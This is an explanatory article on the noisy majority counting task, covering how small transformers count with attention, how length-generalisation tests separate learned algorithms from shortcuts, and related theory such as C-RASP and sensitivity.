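# Noisy majority and other counting tasks as tests of whether transformers learn algorithms or shortcuts

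## What is the noisy majority task?

In the noisy majority task, a transformer (the kind of neural network behind today's large language models) receives a string of digits such as

1 2 0 1 2 2 0 1 =

and has to output whether the string holds more 1s than 0s. This string holds three 1s and two 0s, so the correct answer is "more 1s". The three 2s have no bearing on it. A programmer could write the rule in one line. Researchers nevertheless train small transformers to do the task from examples, because with the rule in hand they can check what a trained model has learned. It may have learned an algorithm, meaning a procedure that gives the right answer on every string of the task, or a shortcut, which scores well on strings like those in training and fails on others.

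### Origin and definition

The task comes from the majority function in logic, which takes a row of bits (0s and 1s) and returns the bit that occurs more often. Complexity theorists use it as a standard example of a function that circuits of AND and OR gates cannot compute if their depth stays fixed and their size grows only polynomially with the input. Transformer theorists adopted it as a test case. Pérez, Marinković and Barceló (2019), in *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures*, used almost the same problem, recognising strings with strictly more a's than b's, to show what a transformer can recognise without any information about word order. Merrill, Sabharwal and Smith (2021), in *Saturated Transformers are Constant-Depth Threshold Circuits*, used majority to separate two idealised kinds of attention.

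Fraknói's master's thesis at Eötvös Loránd University, *Solving Mathematical Problems with Transformers* (2024), added a third digit, 2, and named the noisy majority problem. The 2s are noise tokens, which the model must ignore, so deleting every 2 from a string must not change the answer. Zsámboki, Fraknói and colleagues continued the project in *Do Attention Heads Compete or Cooperate during Counting?* (2025), where they call the task's language Count01. A language, in this formal sense, is a set of strings that fit a rule. Count01 has a vocabulary of eight symbols, and each string consists of a start marker, any number of 0s, 1s and 2s in any order, an equals sign, one of two answer symbols and an end marker.

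The correct answer is "more 1s" when the 1s outnumber the 0s and "not more 1s" otherwise. Ties therefore count as "not more 1s", including strings made up entirely of 2s. This is a convention, and *Trapped by simplicity* (Peters, Deng and colleagues, 2026), which also studies majority, gives ties to the 1s instead. Without noise tokens, a tie can occur only in a string of even length, but with them it can occur at any length, as in 0 2 1.

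The Hungarian researchers use the digits 4 and 5 for the two answers, but not consistently. In the thesis, 5 means "more 1s". In the 2025 paper, "more 1s" is 4 in the formal definition and 5 in the description of a minimal solution. The choice of symbol is arbitrary and doesn't affect the task, but anyone who combines formulas from different pages can end up with the answers reversed, so it is safer to name the answers in words.

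A model must learn to produce the right answer after the equals sign, which requires comparing the two counts, and then to produce the end marker, which requires no counting because it is the same whichever answer comes before it. Zsámboki and colleagues call these the semantic and the syntactic task. Fraknói scored models only on the semantic task. The same few weights have to serve both tasks, which affects how the parts of a trained model combine.

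### The data

Zsámboki and colleagues generated 10,000 strings with a program. For each string, they drew the numbers of 0s, 1s and 2s independently at random, then shuffled the digits. They trained the model on the training strings, used the validation strings to follow its progress and pick the best version, and measured its final accuracy on the test strings.

| Set | Strings | 0s and 1s (each) | 2s | Digits in total |
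|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 7,000 | 0–100 | 0–100 | 0–300 |
| Validation | 1,500 | 101–150 | 0–150 | 202–450 |
| Test | 1,500 | 151–200 | 0–200 | 302–600 |

The last column follows from the other ranges by addition, and it matters for everything that comes out of the test. Even the shortest test string is longer than the longest training string could be. Test accuracy on this dataset is thus always a measure of length generalisation, correct performance on sequences longer than any in training. (Fraknói describes the same ranges but gives the split as 75/15/15, which adds up to 105 per cent; the paper's counts amount to 70/15/15.)

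The test strings are also harder because the split between 1s and 0s is always close to even. In training, 1s can make up anywhere from none to all of the digits that count. In the test set, there are between 151 and 200 of each, so 1s always make up between 43 and 57 per cent of those digits. A string with 152 1s and 151 0s, for example, has a majority of just one among 303 digits, with perhaps another two hundred 2s mixed in.

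Guessing gives a baseline accuracy of about 50 per cent. On average, one test string in fifty is a tie, so a model that always answers "not more 1s" would score 51 per cent. Zsámboki and colleagues observed that models learn early in training to put one of the two answer symbols after the equals sign, which by itself brings them only to 50 per cent.

### How attention can count

A transformer divides its input into tokens, which here are single digits or markers. It first replaces each token with an embedding, a list of numbers adjusted during training. All 1s share one embedding, and all 0s share another. The embeddings then pass through attention heads, each of which computes a weighted average of information from the current token and those before it. The models of Zsámboki and colleagues have a single layer of attention heads followed by an output layer, without the feed-forward network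 that follows attention in an ordinary transformer. The version the researchers studied most closely has 16 heads and embeddings of 32 numbers.

For the answer, only the computation at the equals sign matters. Each head carries it out as follows.

1. It multiplies the embedding of "=" by a learned matrix to obtain a query, and the embedding of every token by two further learned matrices to obtain a key and a value for that token.
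2. It takes the dot product of the query with each key (multiply entry by entry, then add), which yields one score per token.
3. It turns the scores into attention weights with the softmax function: raise e to the power of each score, then divide by the sum of all the results. The weights are positive and add up to 1.
4. It multiplies each token's value by its weight and adds everything up. The sum is the head's output.

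The worked string shows why this suits counting. We can set a head's values by hand so that each 1 has a value of 1 and every other token has a value of 0. We also give every 0 and 1 a score of 5, and give the 2s, the start marker and the equals sign a score of 0. Since e^5 is about 148.4 and e^0 is 1, the softmax denominator is 5 × 148.4 + 5 × 1, or about 747. Each of the five digits that count gets a weight of 148.4/747, about 0.199, and each of the other five tokens gets about 0.0013. The head's output is 3 × 0.199, or roughly 0.6.

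That is very close to three fifths, the share of 1s among the 0s and 1s. If n₁ is the number of 1s and n₀ is the number of 0s, the fraction n₁/(n₀ + n₁) exceeds one half exactly when n₁ is greater than n₀, so a threshold at 0.5 is enough to identify the majority. The head computes this proportion without ever computing the counts, three and two.

The 2s can make this method fail. If the head spread its weight evenly over all eight digits, its output would be 3/8, which is below one half and gives the wrong answer. The head can avoid this by putting very low weight on the 2s, or by giving each 2 the value 0.5, halfway between the values for 0 and 1, so that it doesn't pull the average towards either side. With the second fix, the output is (3 + 1.5)/8, or about 0.56, which gives the right answer.

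Softmax uses the same divisor for every token's weight in a string, so the divisor cancels when one weight is divided by another. The scores depend only on the two tokens involved, so the ratio between two weights is the same in every string, however long. In the hand-made head, a 0 always gets 148 times the weight of a 2 and the same weight as a 1. Zsámboki and colleagues use these attention ratios to characterise the heads of trained models, writing w01 for the ratio between a 0 and a 1, and w02 for the ratio between a 0 and a 2.

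The order of the tokens doesn't matter here. Many transformers add a positional encoding to each embedding, extra numbers that mark the token's place in the sequence. The noisy majority models have none, and a sum is the same whatever the order of its terms, so 1 1 1 0 0 2 2 2 = produces the same output as the original string. Pérez and colleagues proved something stronger for transformers of this kind: two strings with the same proportions of each symbol produce the same output. This rules out parity, the task of deciding whether the number of a's is odd or even, because the strings a and aa both consist entirely of a's but have different parities. It doesn't rule out majority, which depends only on proportions.

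Averaging is essential here. Theorists often simplify attention to "hard" attention, in which a head puts all its weight on one token. On the example string, such a head would return the value of only one digit. Merrill and colleagues analyse "saturated" attention, in which tokens tied for the highest score share the weight equally, and they note that such heads can "count". In the example, the five 0s and 1s tie at a score of 5, so saturated attention would give each one fifth of the weight and return exactly 0.6.

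The output layer does the thresholding. It computes a score for each of the eight symbols in the vocabulary by multiplying the outputs of all heads by learned weights and adding a learned constant. The model predicts the symbol with the highest score. Because the layer only multiplies and adds, it can only draw a straight dividing line through the head outputs.

Unlike the numbers set by hand above, a trained model's numbers start out random, and gradient descent adjusts them. The model turns its scores into probabilities, again by softmax, and the training program computes a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct symbol. The program then uses calculus to find whether slightly raising or lowering each number would reduce the loss, and changes every number a little in that direction. Fraknói repeated this on batches of 128 strings for around 900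 passes through the training data. Zsámboki and colleagues counted the loss only on what follows the equals sign, because the digits before it are random and can't be predicted.

### Three kinds of noise

The only noise in the original noisy majority task is the 2s. Every training string has its correct answer and all its digits are intact, although "noisy data" in machine learning often means data with wrong answers. Other researchers have trained transformers on majority with real errors in the data, but their findings concern a different problem.

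The answer can still be determined with certainty when the sequence contains noise tokens. For example, removing the 2s from 1 2 0 1 2 2 0 1 leaves 1 0 1 0 1, which has a majority of 1s.

Input noise, which Peters and colleagues call feature noise, corrupts the bits themselves. To generate a training example, they draw a clean string of bits, compute the correct answer from it, and only then flip each bit independently with a fixed probability. Suppose the clean string is 1 0 1 0 1 and only the last bit flips. The model receives 1 0 1 0 0 with the answer "more 1s", which is correct for the clean string but not for the one it received. Peters and colleagues then ask whether a model trained on such pairs answers correctly on clean strings.

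Label noise leaves the input alone and falsifies the answer. The model receives 1 0 1 0 1 with the answer "not more 1s".

A single example whose visible majority contradicts its answer could come from either input noise or label noise. Across a dataset the two differ, because input noise changes the majority far more often when the original count is close. If each digit has a 10 per cent chance of flipping, the visible majority of 1 0 1 0 1 is wrong about 22 per cent of the time. For 1 1 1 1 1, where at least three digits must flip, it is wrong less than 1 per cent of the time. Label noise that affects 10 per cent of examples at random changes the answers to both strings equally often.

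Peters and colleagues' task also has irrelevant digits. In one version, the string has 20 bits and the answer is the majority of five fixed positions. The other 15 bits are also 0s and 1s, so a model can distinguish them from the relevant five only by position. In noisy majority, a model can identify the irrelevant digits by their symbol alone, so it can learn to ignore them even without information about position.

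### Why so small a task

Fraknói mainly wanted to understand how small models work and find ways to make them more accurate, rather than build a state-of-the-art model. He wanted to move on to larger models and harder problems afterwards. Zsámboki and colleagues likewise place their work in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a network's behaviour by the computations inside it. They follow a method that other researchers had applied to addition where numbers wrap around, as on a clock face.

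Knowing the correct rule makes it much easier to test whether a model has learned that rule or a shortcut. In noisy majority, each answer is clearly right or wrong, and a researcher can construct a string on which a suspected shortcut would fail. Departures from the correct rule are hard to identify in a language model because nobody can write down the rule for continuing an English sentence. A similar test is possible even when digits are flipped. Peters and colleagues chose functions of few bits so that they could calculate the best prediction rule for the altered data and compare the trained models with it.

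A program can also generate any number of correctly labelled strings, of any length and margin. The training ranges alone allow 101 × 101 × 101 combinations of counts, a little over a million. The 7,000 training strings cover less than 1 per cent of these, so a model that had only memorised them would have little basis for answering the rest.

Finally, the models are small enough for a person to inspect their parameters. The 16-head version has a few thousand. *What transformers learn when they solve majority*, a forum post about the plain task without 2s, describes an even smaller model with one head and embeddings of a single number. Every attention score in that model takes one of two values, one for equal digits and one for different digits, so a trained model's whole attention pattern can be plotted as a single point on a graph.

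## What separates an algorithm from a shortcut on a counting task?

An algorithm for a counting task gives the right answer on every string, however long the string and however close the count, while a shortcut fails on some strings. A single wrong answer therefore shows that a model does not have the algorithm, and evidence from inside the model can suggest which strings to try. Both an algorithm and a shortcut may be highly accurate on new strings from the training ranges, so researchers have to test on other kinds of strings, and their choice determines which shortcuts they can find.

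The word "shortcut" also has several meanings in this literature. It can refer to a rule that relies on an accidental regularity in the training data, to a memorised table of answers, or to a shallow parallel computation that may be entirely correct.

### Accidental regularities and memorised tables

In the training strings of Zsámboki and colleagues, the numbers of 0s and 1s vary independently between 0 and 100, so a string with many 1s usually has more 1s than 0s. A model can therefore often be right by ignoring the 0s and answering "more 1s" if there are over 50 of them and "not more 1s" otherwise.

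The rule is right on 7,651 of the 101 × 101 = 10,201 equally likely pairs of counts, or 75 per cent. When the number of 1s, n₁, is over 50, the rule is right if there are fewer 0s than 1s, which holds for n₁ of the 101 possible numbers of 0s. Adding 51 + 52 + … + 100 gives 3,775 pairs. When n₁ is 50 or less, the rule is right if there are at least as many 0s as 1s, which holds for 101 − n₁ of the possible numbers of 0s. Adding 101 + 100 + … + 51 gives the other 3,876 pairs.

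The number of 1s in every test string is between 151 and 200, so the rule always outputs "more 1s". Its accuracy falls to 49 per cent, whereas always giving the opposite answer would score 51 per cent.

The length split exposes this rule because it compares a count with a fixed number that only makes sense within the training range. The split would also expose any other rule of that type, including one based on the total length of the string. The correct rule compares the two counts with each other, so it works equally well in both ranges.

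A memorised table fails the same test. Suppose that a model ignores the 2s and stores the right answer for every pair of counts that it meets in training. The 7,000 training strings cover about half of the 10,201 pairs. Such a model would score 100 per cent on the training strings themselves. On new strings from the same ranges it would score about 75 per cent, if it guesses whenever a pair is missing, and on the test set, where no stored pair occurs, about 50 per cent. The over-50 rule has almost the same scores on new strings, so these scores can't show which of the two shortcuts a model has. (Memorisation is easier to identify when some training answers are wrong, since no simple rule reproduces random errors.)

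### Shallow parallel computations

In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) use "shortcut" in a different sense, to mean a solution whose number of layers grows more slowly than the length of the string. An automaton is a machine that reads a string one symbol at a time and moves between a fixed number of states, so it takes as many steps as there are symbols. The automaton for parity has two states, "even" and "odd", and switches between them at every 1. A transformer processes all the symbols at once and typically has far fewer layers than the string has symbols, so it must find another method.

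This definition includes a network that stores the answer to every possible input, but for binary strings of length 100 such a network would need 2¹⁰⁰ entries. Liu and colleagues looked only for networks of moderate size. They proved that a number of layers proportional to the logarithm of the input length is enough for every automaton, and that for a large class of automata a fixed number of layers is enough at any length. Parity needs only one layer, in which attention adds up the 1s and the feed-forward network works out whether the sum is odd or even.

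Such a computation can be exact at its intended length, so it is not a shortcut in the sense of a rule that fails. The hand-made attention head that computes the share of 1s among the 0s and 1s is also a shallow parallel computation. It replaces a running count with a single weighted average, and with exact arithmetic it is an algorithm for majority. (Majority is not itself one of the automaton tasks, because a running count can grow without limit and an automaton has a fixed number of states.)

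Liu and colleagues trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using random strings of length 100. For every automaton, the best of 20 runs exceeded 99 per cent accuracy on new strings of the same kind. The models were trained on at most a million strings, far too few for them to have memorised the possible inputs. Yet the parity models became less accurate when the proportion of 1s moved away from one half, and much less accurate on longer strings. An LSTM, a recurrent network that reads one symbol at a time, stayed at 100 per cent in the same tests.

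The slides for Liu, Ash and colleagues' talk on this work, *Thinking Fast with Transformers*, attribute the failure to the feed-forward network. Attention adds up the 1s correctly, but the feed-forward network has only memorised which sums are odd. In random strings of 100 bits, the sum falls outside the range from 35 to 65 only about twice in a thousand strings, so the network has had almost no chance to learn what to do with a sum of 80. When Liu and colleagues plotted accuracy against the number of 1s, they found the errors at unfamiliar counts, as this explanation predicts.

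A sound parallel method can still have a memorised table as its last step. Parity is especially prone to this because the answer changes with every additional 1, so the table needs a separate entry for each sum. For majority, the last step is a single threshold on the proportion of 1s, which leaves much less to memorise.

### What a test on longer strings can miss

Longer random strings are less likely to have nearly equal numbers of 1s and 0s. Suppose a coin flip decides each digit and there are no 2s. At length 11, the smallest possible margin is one, with six 1s and five 0s or the reverse. This happens in 924 of the 2,048 possible strings, or 45 per cent. At length 301, only about 9 per cent of strings have a margin of one. The typical gap between the two counts grows with the square root of the length, while the smallest margin stays at one.

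A model that guesses when the two counts differ by one, and is right everywhere else, would score about 77 per cent on random strings of length 11 and 95 per cent at length 301. Its accuracy would rise with length, despite the same flaw, because near-ties are much rarer among longer random strings. If a model trained at length 11 scores well on random strings of length 301, that may therefore be weak evidence of how it handles near-ties. The noisy majority test set has the same weakness. Only 6 per cent of its strings are ties or have counts that differ by one, so a model that guessed on all of these could still score 97 per cent.

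A slightly misplaced threshold causes a more realistic error. Suppose that a head computes the share of 1s correctly, but the output layer answers "more 1s" only when the share is above 51 per cent. This rule is right on every possible string with up to 50 0s and 1s. It first fails at 51, where 26 1s against 25 0s give a share of 50.98 per cent. It scores 98.5 per cent on the noisy majority training ranges and 88 per cent on the test ranges. The overall test score suggests a model that is a little unreliable throughout, but the errors all fall in one place:

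| Number of 1s minus number of 0s | Share of test strings | Accuracy of the 51 per cent rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or less | 51% | 100% |
| 1 to 6 | 11% | 0% |
| 7 | 2% | 49% |
| 8 or more | 36% | 100% |

Researchers should therefore report accuracy separately for each small margin and generate enough strings at those margins to measure it. They should also separate leads for the 1s from leads for the 0s. If we combined leads of one in both directions, the table's 0 and 100 per cent would average to 50 per cent, and a consistent bias would look like guessing. Length still has to vary, because a lead of one gives the majority symbol 54.5 per cent of the string at length 11 but only 50.2 per cent at length 301.

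### Predicting which counting tasks generalise

Length generalisation became the usual test of whether transformers had learned an algorithm, but in early experiments they generalised to longer inputs on some tasks and not on others that seemed no harder. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) proposed an explanation based on RASP, a programming language whose operations correspond to what transformer layers can do. Their restricted version, RASP-L, leaves out operations that a transformer could represent in principle but would struggle to learn, such as arithmetic on positions. They conjectured that a transformer is likely to generalise to longer inputs if a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length and the training data is varied enough to rule out shorter programs that fit it but fail on other inputs.

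Zhou and colleagues tested the conjecture on mode, a many-symbol relative of majority in which the model must name the most frequent symbol in a string. Mode has a short RASP-L program. With 52 symbols, the models were perfect on strings ten tokens longer than any in training. Models trained on strings of at most 10 tokens still reached a median accuracy of 50 per cent at length 60, where guessing would give about 2 per cent. The researchers had no such program for parity, and their models did no better than chance on strings five or more tokens longer than any in training. Models did generalise on parity when they wrote down the running answer after each 1, which breaks the task into small steps. Most runs trained on lengths above 35 then solved strings of length 50 perfectly.

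Zhou and colleagues presented this as a regularity in models' behaviour and did not claim that a trained model's weights resemble the program. They also had no proof of it, and they could not show that a task had no RASP-L program, because RASP-L lacked a full formal definition.

In *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) addressed both gaps with C-RASP, a precisely defined language that can count the earlier positions meeting some condition, add and subtract the counts, and compare them. A C-RASP program for noisy majority counts the 1s and the 0s, but not the 2s, and checks whether there are more 1s than 0s. Huang and colleagues proved that C-RASP can express majority even without information about position, and that it cannot express parity even with certain kinds of positional information added.

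The guarantee applies to an idealised learner that considers only transformers that are correct on every input up to half of some maximum length, and chooses one that is nearly as simple as possible by a particular measure. If the task has a C-RASP program, then once the maximum length is large enough, the chosen transformer is correct on all inputs up to that length. The theorem does not specify how large the maximum must be. Real training also differs from this idealised learner because it uses only a sample of strings and does not explicitly search for a simple transformer.

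The predictions held up well in experiments. Huang and colleagues trained models on lengths up to 50 and tested them on lengths from 101 to 150, using 17 formal languages and eight algorithmic tasks, one of which interleaves several majority problems. Models generalised on the 13 languages for which the researchers found C-RASP programs, but failed on the four they proved had none. The researchers chose model settings by performance at lengths up to 100, so only the longest strings were a fully independent test. They also mention Chang and Bisk's 2024 work on counting, which found limits to how well transformers generalise in practice, so a trained model may not learn a suitable program even when one exists.

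C-RASP has since become the standard formalism for studying such transformers, according to *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026). Later work has mostly asked how much training is enough. *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (Chen, Ma and Li, 2025) derived limits on the training length required for simple C-RASP programs, using the fact that two different programs of limited size must disagree on some string of limited length. For example, majority checks whether n₁ > n₀, and the faulty 51 per cent rule checks whether 49n₁ > 51n₀. Both are short C-RASP programs, and they first disagree at length 51, so no amount of data up to length 50 can distinguish them. With a threshold of 50.1 per cent, they would first disagree at length 501.

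Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, proved that no method can compute such a limit for every C-RASP program. This result does not affect majority, because its program needs only one level of counting, for which limits are known.

The original theory also had an exception. If a string may contain at most a fixed number of 1s, parity does have a C-RASP program, which lists the permitted even counts, yet transformers still fail to generalise on this version. Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*, explain the failure by the size of the program. A comparison such as "more than 64" covers one continuous range of counts, whereas the even numbers up to 128 form 65 separate ranges. The program for parity must therefore grow in proportion to the limit, while a program for majority with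 a minimum number of 1s grows only with the number of digits in that minimum. Their upper bound on the number of training examples is exponential in the size of the program. The bound fits the observed failures but doesn't prove that parity needs so many examples.

Zetzsche and colleagues trained the same four-layer transformer on both tasks and tested it at two to three times the maximum training length. On majority, accuracy never fell below 96.8 per cent. With the largest minimum they tried, 64, which required training strings of up to 256 symbols, the model reached 99.8 per cent on strings of 513 to 768. On parity, accuracy was nearly perfect with at most four 1s, but it fell to 84.2 per cent with at most 16 and to 74.2 per cent with at most 128. The last score is lower than the model would have got by checking only the maximum and ignoring parity, a rule that would have scored at least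 75 per cent given how the researchers sampled their strings.

The majority scores need similar caution because Zetzsche and colleagues drew the number of 1s uniformly, which makes near-ties rare. At length 125, only about 1.6 per cent of their strings have a margin of one, compared with about 14 per cent of coin-flip strings. The 51 per cent rule would therefore score over 99 per cent on this test. The results are good evidence that the models compare the two counts rather than rely on a fixed number, but they can't show whether the models put the boundary in exactly the right place.

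The contrast between tasks inside and outside C-RASP also holds at greater lengths. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) reports experiments with training strings of up to 200 symbols and test strings of up to 500. Accuracy stayed high for languages in C-RASP and fell with length for the others. This pattern held across seeds. All the tested languages were ones that an automaton can recognise, a class that includes parity but not majority.

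### Can a finite model hold an algorithm at all?

One objection to requiring an algorithm to be right on every string is that no real transformer could meet the requirement, because computers store each number with a limited number of digits. When 1s outnumber 0s by one in a string of length n, the share of 1s exceeds one half by only 1/(2n). In the common 16-bit format, this share rounds to exactly one half once n passes 2,048, and in the 32-bit format once n passes about 17 million. A trained model may fail sooner, because small errors also build up in the scores and sums.

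The theory supports the objection. Yang and colleagues showed that transformers with fixed precision are equivalent to a fragment of C-RASP without subtraction. Programs in this fragment can compare a count with a constant, but they cannot compare two counts at every length, which majority requires. Zhou and colleagues wrote that they neither expected nor observed perfect generalisation over arbitrary lengths, and they named finite precision as one of the likely reasons.

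But the objection applies equally to ordinary software. A program that counts with 32-bit integers also fails on a long enough string, and nobody would call it a shortcut. It fails because it runs out of storage for the count, whereas the over-50 rule fails because of the strings that happened to be in the training set. Zetzsche and colleagues make this precise by showing that, for any maximum length, the fragment without subtraction contains a program that agrees with majority on all strings up to that length, and that the program's size grows only polynomially with the maximum.

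A claim about a trained model should therefore name a range of lengths and margins, for example "right at every margin on strings with up to 200 of each digit". Researchers could check this claim almost completely for the noisy majority models by testing one string for each combination of counts, because these models ignore the order of the digits, apart from tiny rounding differences. There are 201³ combinations, about 8.1 million, and the models are small enough to run on all of them.

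## Can a transformer represent the majority rule, and does training find it?

Researchers can set a transformer's weights by hand so that it follows the majority rule, but on noisy majority, gradient descent from a random start often doesn't find such weights. One attention head with one-dimensional embeddings is enough in principle, yet Zsámboki and colleagues trained that design 650 times without getting a perfect head. Larger models nearly always come close to the rule, but even with 16 heads, only about a third get every test string right.

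### Solutions built by hand

Merrill, Sabharwal and Smith gave the simplest solution, for plain majority without 2s. They set every query and key parameter to zero, so all attention scores are equal and the head averages evenly over the string. The head's output is then the share of 1s, which the output layer compares with one half.

Fraknói worked out a solution for noisy majority with one head and one-dimensional embeddings. Each token's embedding is a single number, which also serves as its query, key and value. The designer picks a large number N and assigns the embeddings like this:

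| Token | Embedding | Attention weight at "=", before normalising |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | N | e^N |
| 1 | N + 1 | e^(N+1) |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Start marker | 0 | 1 |
| = | 1 | e |
| Either answer symbol | N² | (comes later) |

When N is large, the 0s and 1s take almost all the attention. With n₀ 0s and n₁ 1s, the head's output is then approximately

(n₀ × N + e × n₁ × (N + 1)) / (n₀ + e × n₁) = N + e × n₁ / (n₀ + e × n₁).

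The last fraction is a lopsided share of the 1s, because each 1 gets e times (about 2.72 times) the weight of a 0. The threshold has to be lopsided in the same way. In a tie, n₀ and n₁ cancel and the output is N + e/(1 + e), or about N + 0.731. An extra 1 raises the output and an extra 0 lowers it, so the output layer should answer "more 1s" above this value and "not more 1s" otherwise. (The appendix of Zsámboki and colleagues, which repeats the construction, prints this relation the wrong way round.)

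The right answer for a string with three 0s, four 1s and two hundred 2s is "more 1s". With N = 5, the full formula gives an output of about 5.26, below the threshold of 5.73, so the model gets it wrong. Each 2 has 1/148 of the weight of a 0, but two hundred of them together lower the average considerably. With N = 10, a 2 has about 1/22,000 of the weight of a 0, and the output is 10.78, above the threshold of 10.73, so the model gets it right.

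Fraknói's condition is that the number of 2s must be far smaller than e^N. Multiplying out the full formula shows how much smaller. When the 1s lead, the answer is right if

0.731 × e^N × (n₁ − n₀) > (N + 0.731) × (n₂ + 1) + e × (N − 0.269),

where n₂ is the number of 2s. At a lead of one, N = 5 tolerates 15 of them, N = 7 tolerates 100, N = 8 tolerates 246 and N = 10 tolerates 1,497. A model with N = 7 would therefore be right on every possible training string, which has at most 100 2s, and wrong on some of the test strings, which have up to 200. Its errors would all go one way. The 2s can only lower the output, so they can hide a lead of the 1s but never create one.

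The same head handles the end marker. Once the model has written an answer symbol, that symbol's score with itself is N⁴, far above its score with anything else. This raises the head's output to about N², and the output layer predicts the end marker whenever the head's output is that high.

The limit on the 2s comes from this choice of numbers and not from the one-dimensional design. Suppose that a 0 has the embedding −1, a 1 has +1, a 2 and the equals sign have 0, the start marker has −½ and the answer symbols have 10. The query at the equals sign is then zero, which makes attention uniform, as in the solution for plain majority. For a string of n digits the output is

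(n₁ − n₀ − ½) / (n + 2),

which is positive exactly when the 1s lead, however many 2s there are. An answer symbol scores 100 with itself and at most 10 with anything else, so the output after it is close to 10 and signals the end marker. With exact arithmetic, one head with one-dimensional embeddings can thus do both tasks at any length.

This second solution is delicate, though. If the embedding of the equals sign is more than about 0.001 from zero and the other numbers stay fixed, the head misclassifies ties or leads of one near the top of the test range.

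### What separates majority from parity

Circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates cannot compute parity or majority if their depth is fixed and the number of gates is polynomial in the number of input bits. The depth of a circuit is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. A shallow circuit can test whether most of 101 bits are 1s by using an AND gate for every set of 51 bits and a single OR gate to combine them, but there are about 2 × 10²⁹ such sets. A few extra layers reduce the number of gates, but it still grows faster than any polynomial.

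Fraknói reviews what this means for transformers. A transformer whose attention puts all its weight on the leftmost of the top-scoring tokens can compute only what these circuits can, so it can compute neither majority nor parity. A transformer with softmax attention, and numerical precision that grows slowly with input length, falls in a larger class whose circuits may also contain majority gates. Majority is trivial for circuits in this larger class, and parity is easy because they can check, for each odd k, whether the number of 1s is at least k but not at least k + 1.

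Neither circuit-class boundary separates majority from parity, so circuit classes can't explain why transformers learn majority readily and parity badly.

Parity and majority differ in sensitivity, which is the number of single-digit flips that change a string's correct answer. For parity, every flip changes the answer, so every string of length n has sensitivity n. For majority at odd lengths, only strings with a margin of one have nonzero sensitivity. In a string of six 1s and five 0s, for example, flipping any 1 changes the answer and flipping a 0 does not, so the sensitivity is 6.

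| | Parity, length 11 | Majority, length 11 | Parity, length 101 | Majority, length 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average sensitivity | 11 | 2.7 | 101 | 8.0 |
| Strings with sensitivity zero | none | 55% | none | 84% |

The average sensitivity of majority, meaning the average number of digits that would change the answer if flipped individually, grows only with the square root of the string's length. As strings get longer, a growing share of them have no such digits, and a model that responds a little to each digit can get most of these strings right. Parity has no such easy strings, because flipping any digit changes the answer.

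### What random transformers compute

Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) formalize this contrast in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*. They prove that a transformer with weights drawn at random from a bounded range has, with probability 1, some strings of sensitivity zero at every sufficiently large length. Parity has no such strings, so a random transformer almost surely fails to compute it once the strings are long enough. The weights that compute parity at all lengths therefore take up zero volume in the space of possible weights.

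The theorem does not rule out majority, because majority has sensitivity zero on an enormous number of strings. Kövér and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that the weights for majority take up a positive volume, so a random draw would have some chance of producing them.

The theorem relies on two idealisations. First, to "compute" a function, a model must keep its output score at least a fixed distance from zero, on the correct side, at every length. Second, the theorem omits a constant from layer normalisation, the step that divides a token's numbers by their standard deviation. Ordinary software adds this small constant to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero. Kövér and colleagues prove that, with the constant in place, flipping one digit changes the final score by at most an amount proportional to 1/n. No such transformer can then keep the required distance at every length,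 for majority or any other function that ever changes its answer. The distinction between majority and parity appears only when the constant is exactly zero.

The theorem also doesn't apply at ordinary lengths. It guarantees at least n^((D − 1)/(2L) − 5) strings of sensitivity zero, where D is the embedding dimension and L is the number of layers. For a two-layer model with 512 dimensions, this is n^122.75. Since there are only 2^n strings of length n, the guarantee can't hold below a length of about 1,265.

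For the function that returns the first bit, every string has sensitivity 1, because only flipping the first bit changes the output. The theorem excludes this function along with parity, yet every model that Kövér and colleagues trained on it at length 100 learned it perfectly. They acknowledge this limitation. They also extend the argument from random weights to trained ones only by analogy, citing research that links the volume of a solution to how well trained networks generalise. Their abstract calls functions like parity "provably unlearnable", which is a stronger claim than a theorem about random weights can support.

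Their training experiments are more direct evidence. They trained transformers with two to six layers on 10,000 strings of 100 bits, with the other settings picked at random. Every model trained on majority scored perfectly on 1,000 test strings, though the number of models per task is given as ten in the text and fifty in the figure captions. If the bits were coin flips, about 80 of the test strings were ties and another 78 or so had 51 ones and 49 zeros, so the test included many close cases. It included no strings longer than 100 bits.

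None of the parity models reached the right pattern of sensitivities. But parity can be learned at length 100, since the best runs of Liu and colleagues succeeded at that length with up to a hundred times as many training strings.

### How often training finds a minimal head

Training may rarely find a solution even if a transformer can represent it. Zsámboki and colleagues measured how often training succeeds by training models with different embedding dimensions on noisy majority. Each model had one attention head, whose queries, keys and values were single numbers. They judged each head by its separation accuracy, which is the test accuracy of a new linear classifier fitted to the head's output. A "perfect" head scores 100 per cent, which means that its output contains the answer, even if the model's own output layer does not use it properly.

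| Embedding dimension | Training runs | Heads at 98% or above | Perfect heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 100 | 74% | 17% |
| 16 | 100 | 54% | 11% |
| 8 | 100 | 48% | 9% |
| 4 | 100 | 22% | 1% |
| 2 | 300 | 9.7% | 1.7% |
| 1 | 650 | 0.6% | 0% |

The head is the same small size in every row of the table, and only the embedding dimension changes. With a one-dimensional embedding, a single number determines both how much attention a token gets and what it contributes. A head that gives 0s and 1s equal attention must therefore give them equal values, which makes them indistinguishable, unless the query is zero. With more dimensions, the key and the value can depend on different parts of the embedding, so gradient descent can adjust one without disrupting the other. This is a plausible reason for the trend in the table, although Zsámboki and colleagues did not test it.

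They tested whether training heads together helps them learn. With two-dimensional embeddings, 1.7 per cent of heads trained alone were perfect, compared with 0.2 per cent of heads trained in groups of 64. With one-dimensional embeddings, 0.6 per cent of heads trained alone reached at least 98 per cent accuracy, compared with 0.3 per cent of those trained in groups. They conclude that heads do much better when trained separately.

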